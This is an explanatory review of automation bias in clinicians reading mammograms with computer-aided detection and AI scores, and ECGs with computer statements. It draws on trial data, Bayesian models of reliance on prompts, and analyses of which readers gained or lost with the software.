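# Automation bias from wrong computer advice in mammography and ECG reading

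## How clinicians read mammograms and ECGs with a computer's help

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a computer's suggestion over one's own evidence, and so to repeat the computer's errors. Clinicians have been exposed to it for decades when reading two common tests, mammograms and electrocardiograms (ECGs). A mammogram is an X-ray examination of the breast, and software has marked suspicious areas on mammograms since 1998. An ECG is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, which many machines deliver with a printed diagnosis. Clinicians sometimes follow the software when it is wrong, even though they can see the original image or tracing, can disagree with the computer and are responsible for the reading.

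### The screening mammogram and the decision to recall

Screening looks for cancer in women who have no symptoms. England, for instance, invites women every three years from the age of 50 until they turn 71. An examination usually has four images, two views of each breast. The clinician who interprets them, called the reader, is usually a radiologist, though in Britain some specially trained radiographers also read. The reader decides only whether to recall the woman, which means calling her back for further tests such as more imaging or a biopsy, and does not diagnose cancer at this stage.

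Most screening mammograms are normal, and a reader goes through one or two hundred examinations for each cancer found. In *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee (2023) used data from 2.3 million American screening examinations from 2011 to 2018. Readers found 5.3 cancers per 1,000 examinations with ordinary digital mammography and 5.8 with tomosynthesis, a newer technique that images the breast in thin slices. The English rate for 2024/25 was higher, at 9.0 per 1,000, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). England invites women every three years, which leaves more time for cancers to appear between screenings.

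Sensitivity is the share of cancers that readers recall, and specificity is the share of cancer-free women whom they do not recall. The American benchmarks for digital mammography were 87.6% sensitivity and 90.2% specificity. At those rates, about 1,030 of every 10,000 examinations led to a recall, of which 53 led to a cancer diagnosis and some 980 did not. Another 8 women got a negative result but were diagnosed with cancer within the following year. A cancer found after a negative screen and before the next one is due is called an interval cancer.

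American readers record their opinion of a mammogram using standard categories called BI-RADS. In the benchmark study, a screen counted as positive if its initial category was 0 (the reader wants more images) or 3, 4 or 5 (rising degrees of suspicion).

Countries differ widely in their threshold for recall and in how many people read each mammogram. In the United States, one radiologist normally does. European programmes use double reading as standard, according to ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. Two radiologists each read the mammogram, and some form of consensus settles their disagreements. In a Dutch study, *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, double reading led to the recall of 2.33% of 32,980 women and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000. More than a quarter of the recalled women had cancer, compared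 with about one in twenty in the American digital mammography figures. Twice in the Dutch data, one reader wanted to recall a woman, the consensus went against it, and she was diagnosed with cancer before her next screen. A second reader gives some protection against a colleague's mistake, but presumably less when the same software has influenced both.

### Computer-aided detection: marks for a second look

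Computer-aided detection (CAD) is the older kind of mammography software. It reached the market in June 1998, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ImageChecker M1000, made by the Californian company R2 Technology. The machine scanned the X-ray film with a laser, searched the digital copy for possible signs of cancer and showed each suspicious area on a monitor with a mark, or prompt. American clinics later adopted CAD widely.

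The FDA (1998) described the intended order of work in a note for its press staff. The radiologist first reads the mammogram in the usual way, and only then switches on the software, looks at the marked areas and returns to the original film to check whether any were missed. According to the approval order in the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database, the software is meant to reduce "observational oversights".

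The FDA estimated that routine American screening missed 20 cancers for every 80 it detected. In about half of the missed cases, the reader had overlooked the signs. In the other half, the signs were there but looked benign. A prompt from computer-aided detection (CAD) can help with the first kind of miss but can do little for the second, because CAD does not classify what it marks. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, who research software reliability and psychology, stress in the handbook chapter *Computer Aided Detection* that CAD is not a diagnostic tool, since it marks areas of interest and leaves the reader to classify them and make the decision.

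The second-look procedure also has a rule that a reader who decides to recall a woman before seeing the prompts should not drop the recall because no prompt appeared, as Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) explain in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* If every reader followed this rule, prompts could only add recalls, and a missing prompt could never cause a missed diagnosis. But the rule protects only decisions the reader has already made. It doesn't help when a reader searches the film less thoroughly because the software will check it next, or puts off a doubtful decision until the prompts are on the screen.

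Sensitivity and specificity have a second meaning when they describe the software. Its sensitivity is the share of cancers that it correctly prompts, and its specificity is the share of normal cases that it leaves unprompted. CAD can therefore miss a cancer by placing no prompts or by placing them only in the wrong places. A prompt on the cancer counts as a success even if there are many others elsewhere on the image.

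*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports that an early evaluation of ImageChecker found a sensitivity of around 90%, but an average of 2.06 prompts per case. In the three sets of cases used in a British trial, only 23% to 41% of the normal cases had no prompts.

At a rate of 2.06 prompts per woman, the software would place about 2,060 prompts for 1,000 women, six of whom have cancer. Even if it marked all six cancers in both views of the breast, only 12 of those prompts would be on a cancer. A reader who uses CAD as intended would therefore spend nearly all of the second look dismissing prompts.

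### AI support: scores as well as marks

Newer software uses deep learning, in which a program learns what cancer looks like from large collections of examples. It still marks areas, but it usually grades them too. MammoScreen 4, a current product cleared for the US market, assigns a level of suspicion to each finding, each breast and the whole mammogram, according to its FDA clearance summary in Innolitics's device database. It also gives the lesion's location and type, such as a mass or calcifications.

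The order of work has also changed. MammoScreen is a "concurrent" aid, meaning physicians can see its output while they read, so they may not form their own opinion first to compare with the computer's. The intended-use statement for an earlier version, also in the Innolitics database, includes a caution that physicians should not base patient decisions solely on the software's analysis.

Some screening programmes use software's risk scores to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial with more than 100,000 women, the software scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists also used the software to help detect suspicious findings.

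A low score can falsely reassure a reader, which CAD seldom could. CAD could suggest that a mammogram was normal only by leaving it without prompts, and most normal mammograms in the British test sets had at least one. A score of 1 out of 10 is explicit reassurance. If the woman has cancer, that score can mislead the reader, and in a programme like the Swedish one it also means there is no second reader.

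### The ECG and its computer statement

An ECG measures small differences in voltage between points on the skin as the heart beats. The standard ECG has twelve leads, each showing the heartbeat from a different electrical angle. A normal beat appears as a small P wave when the upper chambers activate, a sharp QRS complex when the main pumping chambers activate, and a T wave as those chambers recover. Doctors read the shape, height and spacing of these waves. If the ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave, is too high, a coronary artery may be blocked. A heart attack with this sign is called an ST-elevation myocardial infarction, or STEMI.

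Attempts to have a computer do the reading go back to about 1960. Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues (2007), in *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram*, a statement for the American Heart Association and two other cardiology bodies, break the process into five steps:

1. The machine samples the signal and filters out noise from breathing, muscles and power lines.
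2. It finds the individual beats, separates the dominant type from stray ones and forms an average or median beat for each lead.
3. It locates where each wave begins and ends.
4. It measures the heights of the waves and the intervals between them.
5. It turns the measurements into a diagnosis.

For the last step, older programs apply fixed rules, much like a decision tree. They print a particular diagnosis if, for example, one wave is taller than a set limit and one interval is longer than another limit. A small change near a limit can then change the diagnosis from one tracing to the next. Statistical programs reduce this problem by attaching probabilities derived from databases of well-documented cases. More recent products use deep learning for this step too. The output, called the computer statement, appears on or beside the tracing almost at once.

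An error at any early step carries through to the computer's diagnostic statement. Kligfield and colleagues report that a chest electrode as little as 2 centimetres out of place can lead to important diagnostic errors, including false signs of an old or new heart attack, and that misplaced chest electrodes can alter the computer's diagnosis in up to 6% of recordings. The program also works from the electrical signal, without the patient's history or examination findings. In a European comparison of 15 programs, most performed somewhat worse than the cardiologists. For these reasons, Kligfield and colleagues require a physician to read over every computer report.

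A physician who reads an ECG with a computer's help may not be an expert. *Computer interpreted electrocardiograms* (2017), a review, warns that inexperienced doctors may miss the computer's mistakes and accept its diagnosis uncritically, which can expose patients to useless investigations or dangerous treatment. Expertise does not guarantee a correct reading either. An earlier review, *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms* (2003), compared physicians' readings with those of expert panels and found frequent errors across all specialties and levels of training. It also found substantial disagreement among cardiologists.

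Clinicians know that the computer's ECG statements are unreliable. Most of the 23 British doctors interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025) did not trust them, and several had learned early in their careers to ignore the printout. But the statements could still be hard to ignore. One junior doctor remembered being "terrified" by a tracing with "STEMI" printed at the top, even though the doctor could not find a STEMI on it.

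### Omission and commission errors

Kathleen Mosier and colleagues introduced the term automation bias in 1998, in a study of pilots in simulated flight. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, then tested students on a simplified flight task. The psychologist Linda Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students watched gauges and a map and had to respond to 100 events. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong directions on six others. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right.

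Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directions, even though their own instruments contradicted it. Over all 100 events, however, the aided group did better, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84 for the unaided group. The aided students underestimated the computer's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%.

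The two kinds of mistake are known as omission errors and commission errors. An omission error is missing something because the computer did not flag it. A commission error is accepting or acting on something false because the computer reported it. In mammography, a reader makes an omission error by passing a small cancer as normal because CAD did not mark it, and a commission error by recalling a healthy woman because CAD marked harmless overlapping tissue. With an ECG, a doctor makes an omission error by sending home a patient with a heart attack because the machine printed "normal", and a commission error by starting treatment for a rhythm disorder that the machine reported but the patient does not have.

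A single case can't prove automation bias, because the reader might have missed that small cancer without any software. Cancers that computers miss tend to be hard for people too. The evidence has to come from comparing how people read the same cases with and without the computer's help, or with right and wrong advice, as it did with the students.

The main difference between the two fields is that a mammogram prompt marks a place for the reader to judge, while an ECG statement proposes a diagnosis. A reader who wrongly recalls a woman over a false prompt has normally looked at the marked spot and misjudged it, whereas a doctor can adopt a false ECG diagnosis without examining the tracing. The doctors whom Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues interviewed were divided over whether they would want future ECG software to highlight an abnormality, such as a raised ST segment, or name a condition. Some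 were uneasy about software that supplies the diagnosis, because a highlighted abnormality leaves more room for the clinician's own interpretation. Mammography software has been moving closer to offering a diagnosis, from CAD's simple marks to scores.

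## When following the computer helps and when it costs: a simple model

A CAD product that correctly prompts 90% of cancers may not help its users find more cancers, because the software only places prompts and the reader decides whom to recall. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, therefore treat the reader and the software as two parts of one system, as an engineer would analyse a machine with a backup component. In their model, the system fails on a cancer whenever the reader does not recall the woman, even if the software put a prompt in the right place.

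### Why average accuracy is not enough

Strigini and colleagues begin with how CAD should work. A sign should go unnoticed only if the reader and the software both miss it, and the reader alone should judge whether any sign that is noticed is suspicious.

Suppose CAD software misses 10% of cancers, the reader overlooks 10% and misjudges 10% of the signs they examine, and these failures are independent. Without the software, the reader would miss 19% of cancers, because they would overlook 10% and misjudge a tenth of the remaining 90%. With it, only 1% would go unnoticed and the total missed would fall to about 11%, so on these assumptions CAD can only help.

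Strigini and colleagues doubt the assumptions. The reader and the software are unlikely to fail independently, because a faint cancer is hard for both to detect. If 80% of cancers are easy, and the reader and the software each miss 2.5% of those and 40% of the hard ones, each still misses 10% overall. But both now miss the same 3.25% of cancers, instead of the 1% expected under independence, and nearly all of these are hard ones. The extra 2.25 percentage points are the covariance between their failures, which measures how much they tend to miss the same cancers.

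The other doubtful assumption is that readers search and judge just as well with CAD as without it. To avoid relying on that, Strigini and colleagues move to a more general model, which simply divides cancers into those that the software prompts correctly and those that it doesn't:

chance of a miss = (share prompted × chance that the reader misses a prompted cancer) + (share not prompted × chance that the reader misses an unprompted cancer)

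Average sensitivity can hide a large difference between a reader's chances of missing prompted and unprompted cancers. If the software prompts 90% of cancers, and readers miss 10% of those and 60% of the others, they miss 15% overall. They would also miss 15% overall if they missed 15% of each kind. Sensitivity is 85% in both cases, so a study that reported only that figure would not show whether readers usually miss the cancers the software misses or miss both kinds equally often.

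Even the 60% would not prove automation bias without a comparison with what the same readers achieve unaided.

### Weighing the gain against the loss

That comparison reduces to a short formula. Let *c* be the share of cancers that the software prompts correctly. Let *g* be the gain in readers' sensitivity on those cancers when they use the software, and *h* the loss in their sensitivity on the rest. Then

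change in sensitivity = c·g − (1 − c)·h

Suppose the software prompts 900 of 1,000 cancers, and the prompts raise readers' sensitivity on those 900 by 4 percentage points. Readers then find 36 more cancers. To cancel that gain, they would have to miss an extra 36 of the 100 unprompted cancers, so the break-even value of *h* is 36 points. If the software prompts only 700 cancers, the same 4-point rise yields 28 more. Missing an extra 28 of the 300 unprompted cancers would cancel that gain, so the break-even value falls to about 9 points. Highly sensitive software can therefore help overall even if readers defer to it heavily, but modest deference is enough to cancel the benefit of less sensitive software.

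The formula leaves out healthy women and assumes that specificity stays the same. If readers respond to prompts by recalling more women, both with and without cancer, they will find more cancers, but part of *g* will then come from a higher recall rate that also produces more false alarms.

The British trial of ImageChecker gives a rough idea of real values. Fifty readers each read the same 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with CAD and once without. In *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) counted how often a reader's two decisions differed. On correctly prompted cancers, the decision with CAD was better 147 times and worse 113 times. On the other cancers, it was better 73 times and worse 89 times.

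Many of these changes must be ordinary inconsistency, since readers often judge the same case differently on a second reading. But the odds of a change for the worse were 1.58 times as high when the software had failed, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 3% of the time. The software correctly prompted 45 of the 60 cancers. The counts imply a gain of about 1.5 points on those and a loss of about 2 points on the other 15, for a net gain of roughly 0.6 points. The trial found no significant change in sensitivity. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, conclude from a further analysis that CAD influenced the readers, but that help and harm cancelled out in this sample.

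### Should a missing prompt reassure the reader?

Suppose a reader finds a doubtful area on a mammogram and puts the chance of cancer at 10%. The software has placed no prompts. How much should that lower the reader's estimate?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer. Assume the software leaves 10% of cancers and 27% of normal cases unmarked, which is within the range for the British test sets. Of 1,000 cases like this one, 100 are cancers and 900 are normal. The software leaves 10 of the cancers and 243 of the normal cases unmarked. So 10 of the 253 unmarked cases are cancers, which means the absence of a mark lowers the chance of cancer from 10% to about 4%. That is still more than six times the risk of an average woman in the American screening figures.

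A prompt would have been much less informative. The software marks 90 of the 100 cancers but also 657 of the 900 normal cases, so a prompt raises the chance of cancer only from 10% to 12%. This example fits the 2004 suggestion by Alberdi and colleagues that the absence of prompts may often be more informative than their presence.

But the calculation uses the software's average miss rate, and a doubtful area is not an average case. If the software misses half of the cancers that look like this one, it leaves 50 of the 100 unmarked, along with the same 243 normal cases. The chance of cancer in an unmarked case is then 50 in 293, or about 17%. The missing prompt should have made the reader more worried, because the software leaves cancers of this kind unmarked more often than normal cases.

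The 17% figure depends on the software's specificity staying at 27% for hard cases, where it might well be different. If the software left 60% of normal hard cases unmarked, the figure would be 8.5%, barely below the reader's starting point. Either way, a missing prompt offers little or no reassurance about the kind of cancer the software tends to miss.

A miss rate of one half is not far-fetched. Povyakalo and colleagues graded the trial's cancers by the share of readers who missed them without CAD. The software had correctly prompted 37 of the 45 easier cancers, but only 4 of the 15 that at least half the readers missed. It had also prompted 36 of the 40 cancers that screening had originally detected, but only 9 of the 20 interval cancers, which earlier readers had overlooked. (The two breakdowns give different totals, 41 and 45, but the pattern is the same.)

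These shared blind spots also limit the possible benefit. Without CAD, the trial's readers made 741 errors in 2,994 decisions about cancers. Alberdi and colleagues (2005) calculated that only 314 of those errors were on cancers that the software had correctly prompted. If readers had acted on every correct prompt and made no new errors, their sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 percentage points. The other 427 errors were on cancers that the software had not correctly prompted, so following correct prompts could not have prevented them.

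The break-even point also changes when the software tends to miss the same cancers as readers. The software prompted 37 of the 45 easier cancers, so a 4-point gain on those would be cancelled by a loss of 18.5 points on the other 8. It prompted only 4 of the 15 difficult cancers, so a loss of 1.5 points on the other 11 would cancel the same gain. Deference therefore does the most harm on the cancers for which readers most need help. For the same reason, Strigini and colleagues argue that software that was especially good at detecting the cancers readers find hardest could be very useful even if it were much worse at most others.

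### Searching less, or thinking again

The formula doesn't explain how a missing prompt leads to a missed cancer. The reader may expect the software to mark anything important, stop looking too soon and never examine the cancer. Or the reader may see the abnormality, be unsure what it is, and take the missing prompt as a reason to call it harmless.

If the cause is reduced search, readers will miss some cancers they would have recognised easily had they looked, and they will not have noted the area. If the cause is reinterpretation, they will mainly miss cancers with ambiguous signs, including some they had already marked as worrying. Prompts should then also have the reverse effect, making readers more suspicious of something they had already seen. Eye-tracking can help distinguish the two causes because it records whether the reader looked at the cancer.

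There is some evidence for both mechanisms. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues describe an analysis of 5,839 written reports from the British trial, which recorded the areas readers had marked. With CAD, readers were more likely to examine a prompted lesion, as the designers intended, but also more likely to consider it malignant. They were less likely to detect an unprompted cancer or consider it malignant. The chapter also quotes a reader who was using CAD as a diagnostic aid and said, while thinking aloud about a doubtful case, "without the prompt I'd probably let it go". In the group's follow-up experiments, readers with CAD recalled fewer unprompted cancers than readers without it, which is compatible with either mechanism.

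In a subtler version of the second mechanism, the reader never changes their mind. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) call it a raised diagnostic threshold. Without CAD, a cautious reader would recall a woman with a borderline sign. With CAD, the same reader provisionally decides against recall and waits to see the prompts. If none appears, the provisional decision stands. The woman is not recalled because the prompt was missing, yet the reader hasn't broken the second-look rule, since they never decided to recall her.

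Maltz and Meyer (2001), in *Use of warnings in an attentionally demanding detection task*, found a similar result in a laboratory task with red and green warning cues. Participants tended to ignore cues that were poor guides, but having cues at all changed their general willingness to take risks.

The distinction affects which remedies would work. Requiring readers to record a decision before they see the prompts would reveal any recall they later withdrew. It would not correct a threshold that had already risen, and it could make their search worse if the extra step added time pressure.

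Some errors with CAD have causes other than deference. Alberdi and colleagues point out in the same paper that examining false prompts takes time and attention away from the rest of the image, and that readers may distrust a correct prompt surrounded by obviously false ones. This would make *g* smaller in the formula, because readers would do worse even on cancers the software had marked.

### How much deference is rational?

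A reader can be right to let a missing prompt influence them. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Joachim Meyer, an engineer who studies warning systems, analyses how people ought to respond to warnings. He distinguishes compliance, which means acting when a warning appears, from reliance, which means holding back when none does. Some of each is correct whenever the warnings carry information, but too much compliance produces commission errors and too much reliance produces omission errors.

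Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculate how much an aid should change the evidence a user requires before acting. An ideal user requires less evidence when the aid gives an alert and more when it does not. The right adjustment depends only on how often the aid gives alerts when there is a real problem and when there isn't. In the first Bayes example, a missing prompt should multiply the odds of cancer by 0.10/0.27, or 0.37. A reader who ignored the missing prompt would recall some healthy women unnecessarily. Alberdi and colleagues accept this in the handbook chapter, warning that telling readers to disregard prompts altogether could be "normatively incorrect", meaning that it would prescribe decisions worse than the best available.

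Even perfect weighting often brings only a small benefit, however. Meyer and Kuchar measure detection ability by *d′*, the number of standard deviations between the average strength of the evidence when a problem is present and when it is absent. A person with a *d′* of 1 would judge about 69% of cases correctly if half had the problem and both kinds of error mattered equally. Perfect use of an equally good aid raises *d′* to about 1.3, or 74% correct, while perfect use of an aid half as good raises it only to 1.08. A person who trusts that weaker aid too much can do worse than without it.

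These figures are probably too generous, as Meyer and Kuchar acknowledge, because they assume that the person's information and the aid's are uncorrelated among cases with the same true state. Mammogram readers and CAD examine the same image and tend to miss the same cancers. The right weight also varies from case to case. For the hard cancers in the second Bayes example, a missing prompt should multiply the odds by 0.50/0.27, or 1.85, so a reader who applied the average weight of 0.37 would lower the odds when they should raise them.

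People usually don't give an aid's advice the right weight. Meyer and Kuchar reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that people give too little weight to good aids and too much to worthless ones. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) reports that people used a warning system non-optimally whether or not its warnings were valid.

Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, suggest that one cause of over-reliance is base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how likely something was before the new evidence. Someone who knows that software marks 90% of cancers may feel that a marked woman probably has cancer. But if the software also marks 73% of healthy women, and 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, her chance of having it is below 1%. They offer this as a theory and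 have not tested it. It seems to describe experienced CAD users poorly, since they dismiss nearly every prompt, but it might better describe how readers respond to a high risk score from AI support.

Even a well-chosen weight can help screened women on average but harm some of them. Alberdi and colleagues note in the 2009 paper that a decision aid may reduce the risk for the average patient while increasing it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group. If the cancers that readers miss because of the aid are more dangerous than the extra ones they find with it, total harm could rise even though readers miss fewer cancers.

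Experience with the software may not correct the problem. Most mammograms without prompts are normal, and readers learn to expect this. They discover that the software has missed a cancer mainly when they spot the cancer themselves. According to the handbook chapter, they are therefore most likely to learn the software's weaknesses in the cases where they need it least. When the reader and the software both miss a cancer, the reader gets no sign at the time that anything went wrong.

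## Experiments with CAD prompts on mammograms

The British trial of ImageChecker found no significant effect of CAD on the average reader. Taylor, Champness and colleagues ran it at five screening centres between January 2001 and July 2002 (*Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, 2005). Thirty of the 50 readers were radiologists, and most of the others were radiographers. The organisers wanted to know whether a less qualified reader with CAD could replace a second radiologist (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, 2004).

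Readers read each case twice, once with CAD and once without, at least a week apart. The films hung on an illuminated viewer next to a paper print of the same images, and in the CAD sessions the prompts appeared on the print. Readers marked anything suspicious on the paper and then chose recall, no recall or one of two uncertain options in between. They had trained with the software beforehand and were told to look at the films in the normal way first.

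Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) reported in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* that readers without CAD missed 24.7% of the cancers and wrongly recalled 18.3% of the healthy women. Readers with CAD missed 24.2% of the cancers and wrongly recalled 18.2% of the healthy women.

Taylor and colleagues then designed a second experiment to favour CAD. A reader had previously missed each of the 44 cancers in it, and the researchers gave preference to cancers that CAD had prompted. Among 35 readers, sensitivity rose from 78% to 81% and specificity from 86% to 87%. Neither change was statistically significant, though the sensitivity result came close, and the data are compatible with a gain of up to 6 points. The researchers blame the disappointing results on the many false prompts, the software's poor sensitivity for subtle cancers and the fact that a prompt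 can't help a reader decide what a visible sign means.

Readers' decisions about healthy women in the main trial suggest that they used the prompts, even though the average effect was nearly zero. They wrongly recalled 15.5% of unprompted normal cases without CAD and 9.7% with it. For normal cases with prompts, the rate was 18.9% without CAD and 20.0% with it. Readers apparently took a missing prompt as a sign that the woman was healthy, which was correct in these cases. The trial had too few unprompted cancers to show how the same habit affects decisions about women who have cancer.

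### A test set in which CAD missed most of the cancers

Alberdi and colleagues assembled 60 new cases from the archive that ImageChecker's manufacturer used to train its software. Thirty were cancers. CAD had marked ten of them correctly, marked eleven only in the wrong place and left nine unmarked. In the earlier trial, each set of 60 cases had contained only about five cancers that CAD missed. So that readers would not notice the change, the researchers kept the set the same size, included nearly as many correct prompts as before and did not mention that CAD would perform worse.

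Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial read the new cases with CAD and recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with an average of 76% with CAD in the trial. The original plan had no comparison group, because the aim was to estimate how often readers err when CAD is wrong. But a result this low could mean either that CAD had misled the readers or that the cancers were unusually hard to see. The researchers therefore asked 19 other readers to read the same cases without CAD, and these readers recalled 68% of the cancers.

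| Cancers in the test set | Recalled by readers with CAD | Recalled by readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Unmarked (9) | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers (30) | 52% | 68% |

The gap between readers with and without CAD was widest for the nine cancers that CAD did not mark. Sixteen of the 20 readers with CAD recalled one particular cancer, but at least 18 passed each of seven others as normal. All 20 missed two of those seven. Six of the 19 readers without CAD recalled one of those two, and four recalled the other.

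A conference abstract on the same experiment (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005, *Automation bias in medical decision making*) gives a different gap for unmarked cancers, 46% compared with 88%. This is probably a copying error, because in the full paper both numbers are scores for the group without CAD, one on unmarked cancers and the other on unmarked normal cases.

Six senior readers from the group without CAD looked at the 30 cancers again, this time knowing where each one was. From their comments, the researchers judged that six of the cancers were probably undetectable on a mammogram. Without those six, sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without it, still a significant difference. For unmarked cancers it was 33% and 54%, and for those marked in the wrong place 55% and 67%. Four of the six excluded cancers were unmarked, so the comparison for unmarked cancers rests on only five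 cases.

Readers did not seem to notice how badly CAD had performed. Only ten of the 20 who used it returned a questionnaire afterwards. Eight of the ten thought the new cases were at least as easy as those in the trial. Four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, when the proportion had roughly doubled. Five found the prompts more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting.

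### Did CAD cause the difference?

The researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. They chose new readers partly so that nobody would remember the cases. They report that the groups had similar experience and qualifications, but 12 of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it. This difference may not matter much, because radiologists and radiographers had performed about equally well in the trial.

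A more serious worry is that the readers with CAD recalled fewer women across all types of case. They recalled fewer healthy women and fewer of the cancers that CAD had marked correctly, though the difference for those cancers was not significant. With the six doubtful cancers left out, their odds of recalling a case (recalls divided by non-recalls) were about half those of the other group, for both cancers and normal cases, with or without prompts. The odds ratio was 0.42 for unmarked cancers and 0.47 for correctly marked ones. A group of readers who were simply less inclined to recall women would produce much the same pattern.

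CAD could also have caused that caution by leading readers to hold back on doubtful cases until they saw the prompts. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, so it is weaker evidence that missing prompts mislead readers than the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers suggests.

Another objection is that readers may behave differently when cancer is common. Half the women in the test set had cancer, compared with about one in a hundred or fewer in screening. Alberdi and colleagues reply that both groups saw the same cases, so the number of cancers is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups.

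The readers' earlier experience with CAD is harder to dismiss as an explanation. In the trial they had learned that it prompted most cancers correctly. Alberdi and colleagues did not warn them that it would now do much worse, because a warning would have changed how they used the prompts. The researchers accept that these expectations may have affected how readers approached the unmarked cancers, and that the experimental conditions could have produced the whole effect. Even so, they argue that it reveals a way for CAD to do harm that designers and evaluators should take into account.

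Clinicians in practice also learn to trust software that is usually right, so the trust is realistic, but the experiment exaggerates how often it leads them into error. If CAD missed one cancer in ten, and readers became 20 percentage points less likely to recall the cancers it missed, their overall sensitivity would fall by 2 percentage points, before counting any gain from correct prompts.

Other differences from practice could make the effect larger or smaller. Alberdi and colleagues (2005) point out that British readers normally have a woman's earlier mammograms and medical records, and often discuss difficult cases with colleagues. The readers in the experiments worked as if they were alone. Readers might also learn the software's weaknesses with longer use. During the trial, observers saw readers come to believe that they knew which features it would prompt, and sometimes dismiss a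 prompt because they had expected it.

### Which readers gained and which lost

The trial avoids the problem of unmatched groups because each reader worked both with and without CAD. Taylor and colleagues checked whether CAD affected able and less able readers differently and found no evidence that it did. In 2013, Povyakalo and colleagues examined this again with a method that accounted for both the reader's ability and how hard the cancer was to detect.

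They graded each cancer by how many readers missed it and also scored each reader's ability, calculated as sensitivity plus specificity without CAD, minus 1. Someone who recalls women at random scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

The researchers then fitted two logistic regressions, one for the sessions with CAD and one for those without. Each estimated the probability that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty. Subtracting one estimate from the other gave the effect of CAD for every combination of reader and cancer. Based on the resulting map, the researchers divided the readers at an ability of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5, then compared the groups using the original decisions.

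With CAD, the 44 less discriminating readers gained 1.6 percentage points in sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six most discriminating readers lost 14.5 points on the 15 difficult cancers (interval 3.4 to 25.7). Without CAD, those six had recalled 40% of the difficult cancers and the other readers 29%, so a loss of 14.5 points would put the six slightly below the others.

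That loss amounts to about 13 recalls out of roughly 90 decisions, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the data. Some readers may also have reached the top six partly through luck in the session without CAD, and such readers would tend to do worse in the other session even if CAD had no effect. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this matters, because readers' ability scores did not correlate significantly with their sensitivity. But the correlation was not far from significant (p = 0.08), so this is only limited evidence against a role for luck.

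*CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008), an earlier analysis of the trial, handled the problem better by scoring each reader's ability over both sessions together, so that a lucky session without CAD could not distort the comparison. It still found that CAD made the best 10–20% of readers worse at judging cancer signs of moderate difficulty. CAD had correctly prompted these signs, so deferring to the software cannot explain the loss. The researchers suggest that prompts may distract very good readers, or that the many false prompts may teach these readers to be less suspicious of a doubtful spot when it is prompted.

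The 2013 result is not clear evidence of deference either. When Povyakalo and colleagues divided the cancers by whether CAD had prompted them correctly, the best readers did not do significantly worse with CAD on either group.

The finding about ability may also not apply to experience. *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* compared seven breast radiologists with 13 trainees on 100 sets of digital mammograms. With CAD, the breast radiologists' sensitivity rose from 81.1% to 84.3% and the trainees' from 75.4% to 78.0%, so the more experienced group gained at least as much.

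### The effect of individual prompts

A decision to recall a woman with cancer counts as correct even if the reader was worried about a harmless spot and missed the tumour. For the 2008 analysis, researchers checked how often this happened by using the paper forms on which the trial's readers had marked suspicious areas. They traced the software's prompts and an expert's outline of each cancer onto a transparent sheet, then laid it over each reader's form. They concentrated on the 45 cancers that at least one reader had missed.

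About 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer were based on a feature other than the cancer, so readers' sensitivity in the trial overstates how often they found it. The number of such recalls was 196 both with and without CAD. Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge that the exact share depends on what counts as finding the cancer. It also depends on a single expert's judgement of where each cancer was.

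The 45 cases contained 82 separate signs of cancer. CAD had correctly prompted 48 of them, and readers were 2.0 percentage points more likely to judge these suspicious when they used it. They were 3.7 points less likely to judge the 34 unprompted signs suspicious. The effect was larger for the unprompted signs, but there were fewer of them, so the overall likelihood fell by only 0.4 points, which was not significant. Readers using CAD were also 4.7 points less likely to mark the unprompted signs at any level of suspicion.

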